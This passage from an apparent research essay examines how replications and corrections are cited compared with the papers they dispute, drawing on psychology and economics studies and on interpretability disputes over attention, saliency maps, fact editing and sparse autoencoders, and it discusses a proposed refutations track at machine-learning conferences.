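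Someone deciding whether to write a rebuttal needs to compare its likely citations with those of the paper she would otherwise write, which is seldom as famous as the one she would rebut. Suppose a researcher's ordinary papers collect 10 citations a year, and she rebuts a paper that collects 170. If the rebuttal also gets 10 a year, she has lost no citations, even though the paper she rebutted gets 17 times as many. *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* (Coupé, Logchies and Reed, 2024) sets up the comparison this way, and introduces three methods of estimating how many citations an author or journal would have received by producing original work instead of a replication.

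Some corrections are cited often, though less than the papers they correct. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) tracked citations for four psychological effects that had failed in large multi-laboratory replications. One was ego depletion, the idea that people have a limited supply of self-control that they use up. The replication appeared in July 2016 and had 258 citations by the end of 2019, or about 74 a year. The classic 1998 paper on the effect received 199 in 2019. Another was facial feedback, the claim that people find things funnier when their face is already in a smile. Its replication averaged about 25 citations a year, while the original received 41 in 2019.

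These replications were unusual, though, in being among the first of their kind, and many psychologists probably cited them as models of how to do a replication. One of them tested 13 effects and was cited 316 times, but only 15 of the citing papers also cited the original study of flag priming, one of the four effects that Hardwicke and colleagues followed. Such projects also need dozens of researchers, who have to share any credit.

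Publishing a correction in a prestigious venue doesn't guarantee citations. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025) reviewed replications published as comments in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, between 2010 and 2020. They found that other researchers barely cited the comments. Perhaps economists regard a comment as an appendix to the original paper, or perhaps they don't see it. Either way, publishing corrections in a leading journal may do little for the people who write them if they are labeled as secondary work.

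### What happens to the original's citations

Researchers who take a correction seriously should rely less on the original paper. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found no such effect in economics, even when a comment identified a substantive problem. They also surveyed replicators and original authors, who often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. Some economists who kept citing an original paper may therefore have thought, rightly or wrongly, that its contribution still stood.

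In psychology, estimates of how failed replications affect citations of the original study range from no detectable change to a modest decline. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, examined 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Compared with successful replications, failed ones reduced citations of the originals by 5% to 9%, which was not significantly different from zero. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, analysed 95 replications from the same project and found little evidence that citations adjusted. Because the two studies share most of their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

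Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate, using each paper as its own control. Citations to a paper normally rise for some years and then fall, so they modelled that curve and tested whether citations dropped below it after the failed replication. The model predicted 20.8 citations a year after the failure instead of 24.1, a decline of 14%, and the shortfall grew with time.

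These results are compatible. Clark and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 100 failed replications to have an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop. Von Hippel had fewer, because his 98 articles included successes. A 14% drop could easily have gone undetected in his sample.

It is less clear whether failed replications caused the drop. Psychologists became much more suspicious of small experiments during the same years, so a paper with a small experiment might have lost citations even without a failed replication. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and recommend comparing papers that failed to replicate with similar papers that nobody has tested. Josefina Weinerova presented an analysis along those lines, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, at a conference in May 2026. It draws on a library of more than 1,000 replications from several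 fields and matches each failed study with controls.

Retraction reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. *Self-correction in science*, a study of retracted papers, found that retraction cut citations by more than half in the following years, though the papers still received about two a year. One likely reason is that a retraction notice is attached to the paper itself, whereas readers have to find a failed replication separately. Retraction also often implies misconduct, which gives people another reason not to cite the paper. Interpretability researchers hardly ever retract papers.

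### Whether unreliable papers attract more citations in the first place

A related question is whether reliable papers are cited more than unreliable ones even before anyone publishes a correction. If they aren't, a researcher who spends an extra month checking a result gives up citations as well as time.

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, and received about 16 more a year. After the replications appeared, the yearly gap narrowed by only about one citation, which could easily have been chance.

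Experts who bet on the outcomes had predicted fairly well which papers would fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that reviewers knowingly apply lower standards to interesting results. They could not test this because they had no data on rejected papers.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, disputed the finding on statistical grounds. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean. In their data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639, so the standard deviation was about 710 citations rather than the roughly 21 that a Poisson model implies. Underestimating the spread this much can make noise look like an effect.

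Raff also reran a simple version of the analysis six ways, changing the statistical model, the source of the citation counts and the fields included. None of the six showed that unreliable papers received more citations. Google Scholar counts showed no relationship, while Semantic Scholar counts showed that reliable papers received more, although the two indexes agreed closely on yearly counts. Raff attributed the differing results to pooling fields with very different citation rates. If a field has both high citation counts and many failed replications, papers that failed to replicate will appear to be cited more in the pooled data, even if replication makes no difference to citations within any field.

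His own model works with yearly counts instead of totals. Leaving out some details, the expected number of citations for paper $i$ in field $f$, $t$ years after publication, is

$$\mu_{i,t} = e^{\,b_f + \beta_f r_i}\; g^{\max(t-s,\,0)},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the paper replicated and 0 if it failed. The term $b_f$ sets the normal citation rate for the field. The coefficient $\beta_f$ is the quantity of interest. At zero, replication makes no difference, and at 0.1, papers that replicate get about 11% more citations. The remaining factor describes how citations grow or shrink by a factor $g$ each year after a delay of $s$ years. Papers share a small pool of these growth patterns, and the model estimates separately how often each pattern occurs among papers that replicated and papers that failed.

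The actual count each year follows a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter $\varphi$ that lets the variance exceed the mean:

$$\text{variance} = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{\varphi}.$$

The model is hierarchical, meaning that it gives each field its own $\beta_f$ but assumes that these values come from a common distribution. The estimate for a field with few papers, such as economics with 18, is therefore based partly on data from the other fields. Another component allows for years in which a paper gets no citations.

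With either index, Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. He also added medicine, where papers that replicated received more citations.

Raff's objections apply less strongly to the published analysis than to his own reruns. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy allowed each replication project its own average, which deals with much of the pooling problem. They also used robust standard errors, the usual protection when Poisson's assumption about the variance fails. Raff could not work out why they reported 80 papers when their data contained 139, but their methods section suggests a reason. They kept only papers that experts had bet on, which were 41 of the 100 psychology studies, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Adding the other 59 psychology studies to those 80 gives 139.

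The original finding is still fragile. The estimated gap was largest for the 21 papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that it is small and not significant within the psychology project alone. A safer reading is that reliable papers in these fields aren't cited more than unreliable ones, which is a problem even if they aren't cited less.

In machine learning, Raff compared citations among papers he had previously tried to reproduce himself. The ones he reproduced received more citations, as did papers with public code. This is encouraging for careful authors, but it has little bearing on correctors. Nearly 100 papers had failed, but Raff withheld the titles from the original data release because he feared that people would read "not reproducible by this author" as "not reproducible" and that the list would distress junior researchers. He still received some heated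 emails about the work. Because the failures never became public corrections of particular papers, other researchers couldn't have responded to them by citing those papers less.

The causal direction is also uncertain. Popular methods get tutorials and discussion that make them easier to reproduce, so citations may partly lead to reproducibility. Raff chose many of the papers because they interested him, so the sample is unrepresentative in ways that are hard to correct for.

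Raff also found that papers whose final venue was a workshop received fewer citations, while technical reports posted without a venue showed no clear difference. He wonders whether readers think less of a paper that never got beyond a workshop. Another possibility is that the strongest workshop papers move on to conferences, so the ones that remain are weaker.

### How often later papers mention the correction

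A paper can keep all its citations after a correction and still do little harm if the people citing it mention the problem. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked about 2,000 papers that cited a study after a failed replication of it came out. Only 12% acknowledged the failure. The share was 15% for the *Nature* and *Science* papers and 9% for the economics papers. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of papers citing an original study also cited the replication.

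His figure probably understates how often researchers mention an ordinary correction. The 2015 project reported 100 replications in one article, which, as Hardwicke and colleagues observe, did not cite the original studies. A psychologist searching for papers that cite one of those studies would not have found the article.

Hardwicke and colleagues chose four effects whose replications should have been likely to influence later papers. The replications used between 23 and 211 times as many participants as the original studies, were preregistered, found effects close to zero and attracted a lot of attention. The team read hundreds of citing papers and recorded whether each treated the original finding as true.

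The share of favourable citations to the facial feedback paper fell from 88% in the year before the replication to 78% afterwards. For the classic ego depletion paper, it fell from 79% to 77%. By 2019, only 18% of papers citing the ego depletion original also cited the replication, a slightly smaller share than two years earlier. For facial feedback, that share rose from 13% to 41%.

The exception was a less famous study of ego depletion, on which the replicators had based their procedure. More than 88% of later papers citing it also cited the replication. It had only 36 citations in total, so its readers were probably specialists who followed the dispute. Most interpretability results also have a fairly specialist readership, which is a reason to expect corrections to be cited more often than in psychology at large. But researchers elsewhere in machine learning who cite a famous interpretability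 paper for one sentence of background may resemble the people who cite the 1998 ego depletion paper.

About half of the papers that cited both the original and the replication but still favoured the original gave a reason. Across all the papers that defended an original, 45 of the 58 arguments were that the replication had used different methods or that the effect appears only under certain conditions. In effect, psychologists were arguing that the finding was fragile rather than false, which may be true in some cases but is easy to say about any failed replication. Few of the defenders were original authors or their past collaborators, so loyalty explains little of this defence.

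Researchers who cite a disputed paper without mentioning its rebuttal don't always believe the disputed claim. A 2006 paper on ocean ecosystems caused an outcry by projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited it and found that only 11% referred to the projection. Researchers who cited the paper without referring to the projection had little reason to mention a rebuttal of it.

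Another explanation is that researchers do not know the correction exists. Von Hippel points out in *Methods*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of his work, that search engines such as Google Scholar favour papers that already have many citations. A researcher looking up a finding therefore sees the original well before the newer paper that contradicts it. Von Hippel recommends that journals require authors to cite known replications, and that reference software flag replications, as some programs already flag retractions. A journal's rule would not apply to interpretability researchers who post preprints, but software could still warn them.

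### One critique in machine learning

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give an example close to interpretability in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. In *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, They are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that the small alterations that fool an image classifier exploit patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right label. Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, published in the peer-reviewed online journal Distill, in which he constructed alterations that fool a classifier without containing any such pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the critique has 2% as many citations as the paper it answered.

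This shows that a peer-reviewed critique of a prominent paper can go almost uncited. It can't show how common that is, particularly since Schaeffer and colleagues chose the example to support a proposal, and it can't isolate the effect of the venue. Nakkiran's critique was short, and Distill published it as one of several comments, so a researcher could cite the whole discussion instead of his part. He also narrowed the original claim more than he refuted it. Ilyas and colleagues needed only some adversarial examples to be features, and his result doesn't contradict that.

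Some corrections never appear in a paper that others can cite. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, whose 2014 paper has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that his co-author's results were not reproducible, but for years anyone who wanted to verify this had to piece it together from comments scattered across the internet.

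### Comparing citations within interpretability

None of these studies covers interpretability, so the size of its citation gap is unknown. Several well-known disputes could serve as test cases. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced factual knowledge in language models to particular middle layers and edited facts there. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact barely predicts which layer is best to edit. Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels to find what a model treats as true, and Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that such probes find whatever feature is most prominent, whether or not it is knowledge. Li and colleagues (2022) studied a network trained on the board game Othello, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) reinterpreted how it represents the board. The dispute over group operations is a fourth test case.

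Simple citation totals for these papers would be misleading, mainly because people cite the originals for so many other purposes.

| Original | Later paper | Months between first preprints | Reason to cite the original without endorsing the disputed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Hase and colleagues | 11 | Its editing method and test data |
| Burns and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | 12 | Its probe, as a baseline for new ones |
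| Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | 10 | Evidence that a network tracks the state of a game, which the later paper supports |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues | 10 | The small networks, as a test case for other methods |

Age is easy to adjust for. In October 2026, the paper by Meng and colleagues is 56 months old and the one by Hase and colleagues is 45 months old, so if both were cited at the same yearly rate, the older paper would have about 24% more citations. For the other three pairs, the difference would be between 27% and 35%. If one of the originals had ten times as many citations as its correction, age would explain very little of the gap.

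Citations of a paper for its use as a tool are much harder to adjust for, because someone has to read the citing sentences, as Hardwicke and colleagues did. A researcher who compares a new editing method with Meng and colleagues' method has to cite them, but may fully accept what Hase and colleagues found. Corrections seldom provide a method or dataset that other people need, which limits their citations even when everybody agrees with them. The counts should also all come from one index on one day. Raff's conclusions changed with the index, and these differences could matter a lot for papers with only a few dozen citations.

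### The attention dispute

Some interpretability critiques do get cited. In 2019 two papers disagreed over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and both became standard citations. An attention layer assigns each word in the input a weight, with all the weights adding up to one, and passes on a weighted average of the words' activations. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map, assuming that the highlighted words were the reason for the prediction.

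Jain and Wallace tested that assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output was to the word, and how much deleting the word changed the output. The attention weights generally agreed only weakly with these measures.

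Then they tried changing the weights of a trained model while leaving everything else fixed. Shuffling them often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the model's own weights $\alpha$ that would leave its prediction $\hat y$ almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\tilde\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha),\hat y(\tilde\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

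JSD and TVD both measure how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Very different attention weights often kept the prediction within that tolerance. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if a heat map highlighting "terrible" and one highlighting "the" go with the same prediction, neither can be called the explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied a few months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in weights it would never have produced reveals little about the ones it did produce. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative does not discredit the first.

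In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed their own tests. They made all the attention weights equal and found that the model did about as well on some datasets. Those datasets were poor tests of whether attention explains anything, because the model hardly needed it. They retrained models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies when nobody deliberately alters it. They also trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words, which is harder than altering the weights one example at a time. They then gave the attention weights from each model to a simpler network that looked at words without their context. Weights from the ordinary models generally helped this network more than weights from the imitating models, which suggests that ordinary attention picks out informative words.

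Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the earlier experiments had not ruled out attention as an explanation of predictions, though they did not prove that it is one. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects an explanation to do.

Several features of the dispute probably helped both papers get cited. Jain and Wallace were criticizing a common practice, so there was no single famous original for people to cite instead. Anyone who wanted to show an attention map, or to avoid showing one, had a reason to cite them. The reply offered tests that other researchers could reuse. Both papers appeared at major language-processing conferences within the same year, and their matching titles made it awkward to cite one without the other.

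Citing a correction together with the paper it corrects is very good for uptake, at least as citation studies measure it, but it can be superficial. Someone can cite both papers in a sentence such as "whether attention provides explanations is debated" without having read far enough to know which models were tested or what "explanation" means in each paper.

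## How main conferences treat corrections, and the proposal for a separate track

Main tracks accept corrections of interpretability claims, as the disputes over group operations and attention showed. It is less clear how much else a correction needs to offer, but three more accepted papers, on saliency maps, editing facts in language models and SAEs, suggest that it needs to offer quite a lot.

### Saliency maps and random networks

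Since nobody knows what the right saliency map looks like, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested only whether a map depends on the network at all. In their first kind of test, the control with random weights, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of the labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so a method that produces much the same map for it as for a properly trained network can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

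Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. Plain gradients measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the score of a class, while GradCAM builds a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation alters the plain gradient by setting negative values to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU. This makes the maps look cleaner, but they hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

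Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradient along a path from a blank image $\bar{x}$ to the real image $x$, then multiplies by the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $S$ is the class score. After randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, but the signs of the pixels no longer matched the original. The outline survives because the image itself is a factor in the formula, so the bird shows through whatever the gradients are.

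The first version of this work did not make the distinction between outline and signs. In an ICLR workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), most of the same team claimed that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the finding for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. They had helped invent the method and so had an interest in defending it, but their argument is easy to check.

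The workshop paper had dropped the signs and compared how two maps rank the pixels. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of a typical image is black. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so those pixels tie for last place in both maps. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are in unrelated orders, the rank correlation is about

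$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2},$$

which is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Two maps can therefore look almost identical on this measure without agreeing about anything except where the digit is. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. With the signs restored, it fell to zero. They tested only integrated gradients on MNIST, and were careful to add that none of this showed the maps to be trustworthy.

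The conference version reports the correlations both with and without signs. NeurIPS reviewers therefore saw a better correction than the workshop version, partly thanks to the people the paper criticized.

NIPS (2018), the conference now called NeurIPS, published the paper's three reviews. Two reviewers praised the tests as original. One of them gave the paper a 7 for its novelty and potential impact, but suspected a mistake in some of the maps and said they wouldn't argue too strongly against rejection. The other raised their score to 8 after the authors added more methods and some results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The third rated the paper marginally below acceptance, saying it relied too much on looking at pictures and barely discussed why methods failed.

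None of the reviewers objected that the paper only criticized other people's work. They treated it more as a proposal for a new metric. One suggested naming the metric so that other papers could cite it and optimize for it, and another wanted a recommendation of which saliency methods to use. We can't tell from one set of reviews how often reviewers dismiss corrections as unoriginal, but the new tests clearly helped here.

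Other researchers did optimize for the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposed comparing the gradients for every label a network could give, instead of using only the chosen label's. Similar tests were later applied to SAEs, including Heap and colleagues' test with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) borrows the title and the approach to test whether SAEs beat random baselines.

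### Corrections to the sanity checks

Later work then corrected the tests themselves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task could explain the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and a map for a random network might well do the same. Similar maps would then give no evidence about the method.

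They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed on this task. Their evidence is a set of example images, which is a little awkward given what Adebayo and colleagues found about judging maps by eye, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the network.

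In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that the conclusions about images don't directly carry over to text. But the researchers supported one of the original explanations, that multiplying by the input adds the input's structure to the map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went after the measurement. The tests often score the similarity of two maps $A$ and $B$ with an index called SSIM, which includes the factor

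$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that outputs random dots would therefore score very well and pass. Plain gradients in ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain why they pass.

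Binder and colleagues also argued that accurate maps should stay partly the same when only the upper layers $g$ are random and the lower layers $\phi$ are still trained. If $\phi$ discards the surface of a lake behind a fish, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it, so the lake should stay blank in every map. This is convincing for partial randomization. It explains less about why guided backpropagation's maps also didn't change when the randomization reached the bottom layer, because no trained $\phi$ was left.

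They also found that when they blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation was better than plain gradients at identifying the parts that mattered. This gave them another reason to doubt the tests. A researcher who discarded guided backpropagation in 2018 because it failed them may have discarded the more useful method.

The 2018 paper's advice not to trust a saliency map just because it looks right has held up well, and its critics accept that a map should depend on the model. Their criticism has weakened the case for using the tests to rank methods. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", but they also wrote that methods that failed the tests could not support tasks such as debugging a model.

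### Locating a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) questioned the seemingly obvious inference that if certain layers of a language model store the fact that Paris is in France, those should be the layers to edit to make the model say something else.

Meng and colleagues had located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the prompt's subject ("Paris"). Their editing method, ROME, works well. It rewrites a weight matrix in one of the early-to-middle layers, where the tracing effects were largest on average.

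Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, then edited each fact at several layers. A substantial share of the facts appeared to lie outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, but editing at the usual layer still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were very slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there more strongly, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero.

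They also measured how well each factor predicted the success of an edit.

| Predictor | Share of variation in ROME's success explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| How strongly tracing located the fact there | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from that one bad layer. But the result isn't only a side effect of ROME working at almost every layer. They also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, and that was on an artificial task they had designed to resemble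 tracing as closely as possible.

Their tentative explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing could then correctly show where a fact is without showing where to edit it. This corrects an inference more than a measurement, and it doesn't undermine ROME itself. But many other researchers had edited a component to confirm that they had located a behaviour correctly, and their evidence is now weaker too. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2023. Its acknowledgements thank Kevin Meng and David Bau, two of the people whose work it corrects, for helpful discussions.

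### SAEs against ordinary probes

The third case has no single original claim. By 2025 many researchers hoped that SAE features corresponded to the concepts a model uses, but they had mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if this hope were right, SAEs should help with something practical. They chose probing because a probe that reads a few meaningful features should need less data, and be harder to mislead, than one that reads thousands of raw activations.

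They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. For each task, they found the $k$ features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a simple classifier on those features, usually with $k$ = 16 or 128. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

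With this many probes, some SAE probe will win on some task by luck. To account for this, they used a procedure they call the quiver of arrows. For each task, they picked the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, then compared the two choices on fresh test data. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered average performance.

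They had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, so they tested them with as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

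This was partly a self-correction. Kantamneni and Engels began the project in a two-week research sprint with Neel Nanda and called their first forum post "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later added a note that the results were now "substantially more negative". An ordinary probe had done just as well on the examples that had most excited them. Another co-author, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had helped develop the type of SAE they tested. Kantamneni and colleagues published the negative results at ICML 2025.

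People soon disputed how much the SAE probing work showed. In a LessWrong discussion, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a participant called it unfair to use the same layer for every task. The participant argued that a concept might be spread over many features at that layer but captured by a few at another, and that this spread would hurt a probe limited to a few features much more than one without that limit. In an exchange about related work, Sam Marks denied that probing experiments test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply.

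In an ICML position paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) conceded that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argued that they are especially good at revealing unknown ones. Probing can't test the second claim, since a probe starts from a known concept. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the case for SAEs harder to refute, because nobody has a list of the unknown concepts an SAE should find.

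Researchers had a similar argument about steering, which means altering a model's activations to change its behaviour. The Stanford web page *Methodological disaster zone* recounts that a paper subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" soon drew a reply called "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". An adviser to the first team marked the exchange with an AI-generated song insulting both sides.

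### What accepted papers can and can't show

All three corrections included something other researchers could use. Adebayo and colleagues offered two tests, Hase and colleagues introduced new kinds of editing task, and Kantamneni and colleagues provided a set of 113 tasks with a fair way to compare methods. The work they corrected was also popular enough that reviewers would have heard of it. None of the three was accepted just for reporting that one experiment in one moderately known paper didn't work.

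The critics were also well placed. Been Kim, then at Google, co-wrote both the saliency paper and the editing paper, and Nanda is one of the best-known researchers in the field. None of the three papers condemns the work it criticizes. Hase and colleagues, for instance, insist that causal tracing has taught people something about how models store facts. A moderate conclusion is often accurate, and it is probably easier to get past a reviewer who uses the method.

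Corrections without a new test could be rare in the proceedings because reviewers reject them or because few researchers submit them, so none of this shows that reviewers demand a new test. Suppose researchers submit 40 corrections with a new test and 40 without, and a conference accepts 30% of the first group and 5% of the second. It publishes 12 and 2. If the conference accepted 30% of both groups, but researchers submitted only 7 corrections without a new test, it would again publish 12 and about 2.

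Testing whether main conference tracks are biased against corrections requires looking at rejected papers. ICLR keeps its reviews of rejected papers online, so someone could collect the rejected corrections and count how often reviewers complained about novelty. Until someone does, the claim of bias rests on anecdotes and on an inference from how reviewers usually behave.

### After a conference has published a paper

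Even a good correction published in a conference's main track leaves the original paper unchanged. In arguing for a "Refutations and Critiques" track, Schaeffer and colleagues compare conferences with journals, whose standing editors can attach an erratum or force a retraction. By their account in mid-2025, the largest machine-learning conferences had no editorial board with the power to remove a clearly flawed paper, and authors had no official way to attach corrections to their papers. Authors could withdraw a paper after acceptance, but nobody could make them, and they seldom did even when they admitted mistakes.

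Conferences also didn't link papers to their published critiques. Someone who downloads the 2018 saliency paper from the proceedings won't learn that Binder and colleagues disputed its scoring. Citation indexes help a little, but in a list of thousands of citing papers the critiques look like all the others. In interpretability, where most problems are overstatements, a link would probably help more than the power to retract papers. Retracting the ROME paper because its authors gave a doubtful reason for choosing layer 6 would be absurd.

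Conferences rewrite their calls for papers every year, so any of these rules may since have changed.

### The proposed track

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that peer review can't reliably catch errors before publication. Reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks, while finding and proving a deep flaw often takes much longer. NeurIPS submissions grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025, and the number of qualified reviewers hasn't kept up. They therefore want more papers to be corrected after publication.

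They give several examples of prominent papers that needed it. An ICML 2022 paper with an outstanding-paper award claimed that a way of condensing training data protected privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that it protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that one proof assumed something stronger than what it proved. Another example is close to interpretability. A paper in *Nature* and two at NeurIPS claimed that networks trained to keep track of their own position develop activity patterns like those in mammalian brains. Schaeffer and others showed that the training task wasn't responsible, and that the researchers had built the patterns in through subtle design choices. (Several of the examples are the proposers' own critiques. They know the problem first-hand, but they would also benefit from the remedy.)

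Their evidence that reviewers resist such work is thin. They report that Andreas Kirsch sent a critical paper to the journal TMLR rather than a conference because TMLR explicitly invites reproducibility studies. Even there, he had to push back hard against reviewers' indifference before the journal accepted the paper. They suggest that reviewers who don't care about the original paper won't care that it is wrong, while the few who do care may be its authors' colleagues. That sounds plausible, but TMLR did accept Kirsch's paper, and many people who submit ordinary papers also complain about indifferent reviewers.

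In another of their anecdotes, a researcher found that the paper introducing a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned competitor. He said publicly that the research community wouldn't value a paper pointing this out, so he left the finding on Twitter.

The proposed track would run alongside the main track at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, perhaps after a pilot. It would accept failed replications as well as papers arguing that a reproducible result was misinterpreted, and the second kind would suit interpretability well. Reviewers would judge whether a submission is rigorous, addresses a central claim, and is constructive and professional in tone, and how much it changes what people believe about an influential paper. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes. As a sample, the proposers released a critique of an ICLR 2025 oral paper, using that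 paper's own code to argue that its evidence doesn't support its main claim.

These criteria would still exclude some corrections. Judging a critique by its target's influence favours critiques of famous papers, so moderately influential papers would remain as neglected as before. Schaeffer and colleagues would also reject submissions that only dispute who deserves credit for an idea. Yet one of their own examples is mainly such a complaint, in which Francesco Orabona, one of the proposers, argued that the core of an award-winning paper was eight years old.

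The role of the criticized authors needs more work. The proposers want a check that these authors know about the objections and have had a proper chance to respond, and they suggest giving them some special part in the review. This would expose some bad critiques, as Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows. But the proposers also complain that reviewers with ties to the original paper aren't neutral, and its authors have the strongest ties to it. The proposers don't specify whether the authors could influence the decision or only comment, which seems much safer.

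The model for the proposed track is the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021. Its organizers had cited the shortage of dataset papers at NeurIPS as evidence that people had too little incentive to publish them there, and had argued that the usual review criteria didn't fit such papers. Both points apply to corrections. The comparison is weaker on citations, since datasets get cited by the people who use them and corrections mostly don't. A separate track could give people who write corrections a respectable publication for their CVs, but it might not increase citations any more than the *American Economic Review* has for the comments it publishes.

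### Objections to a separate track

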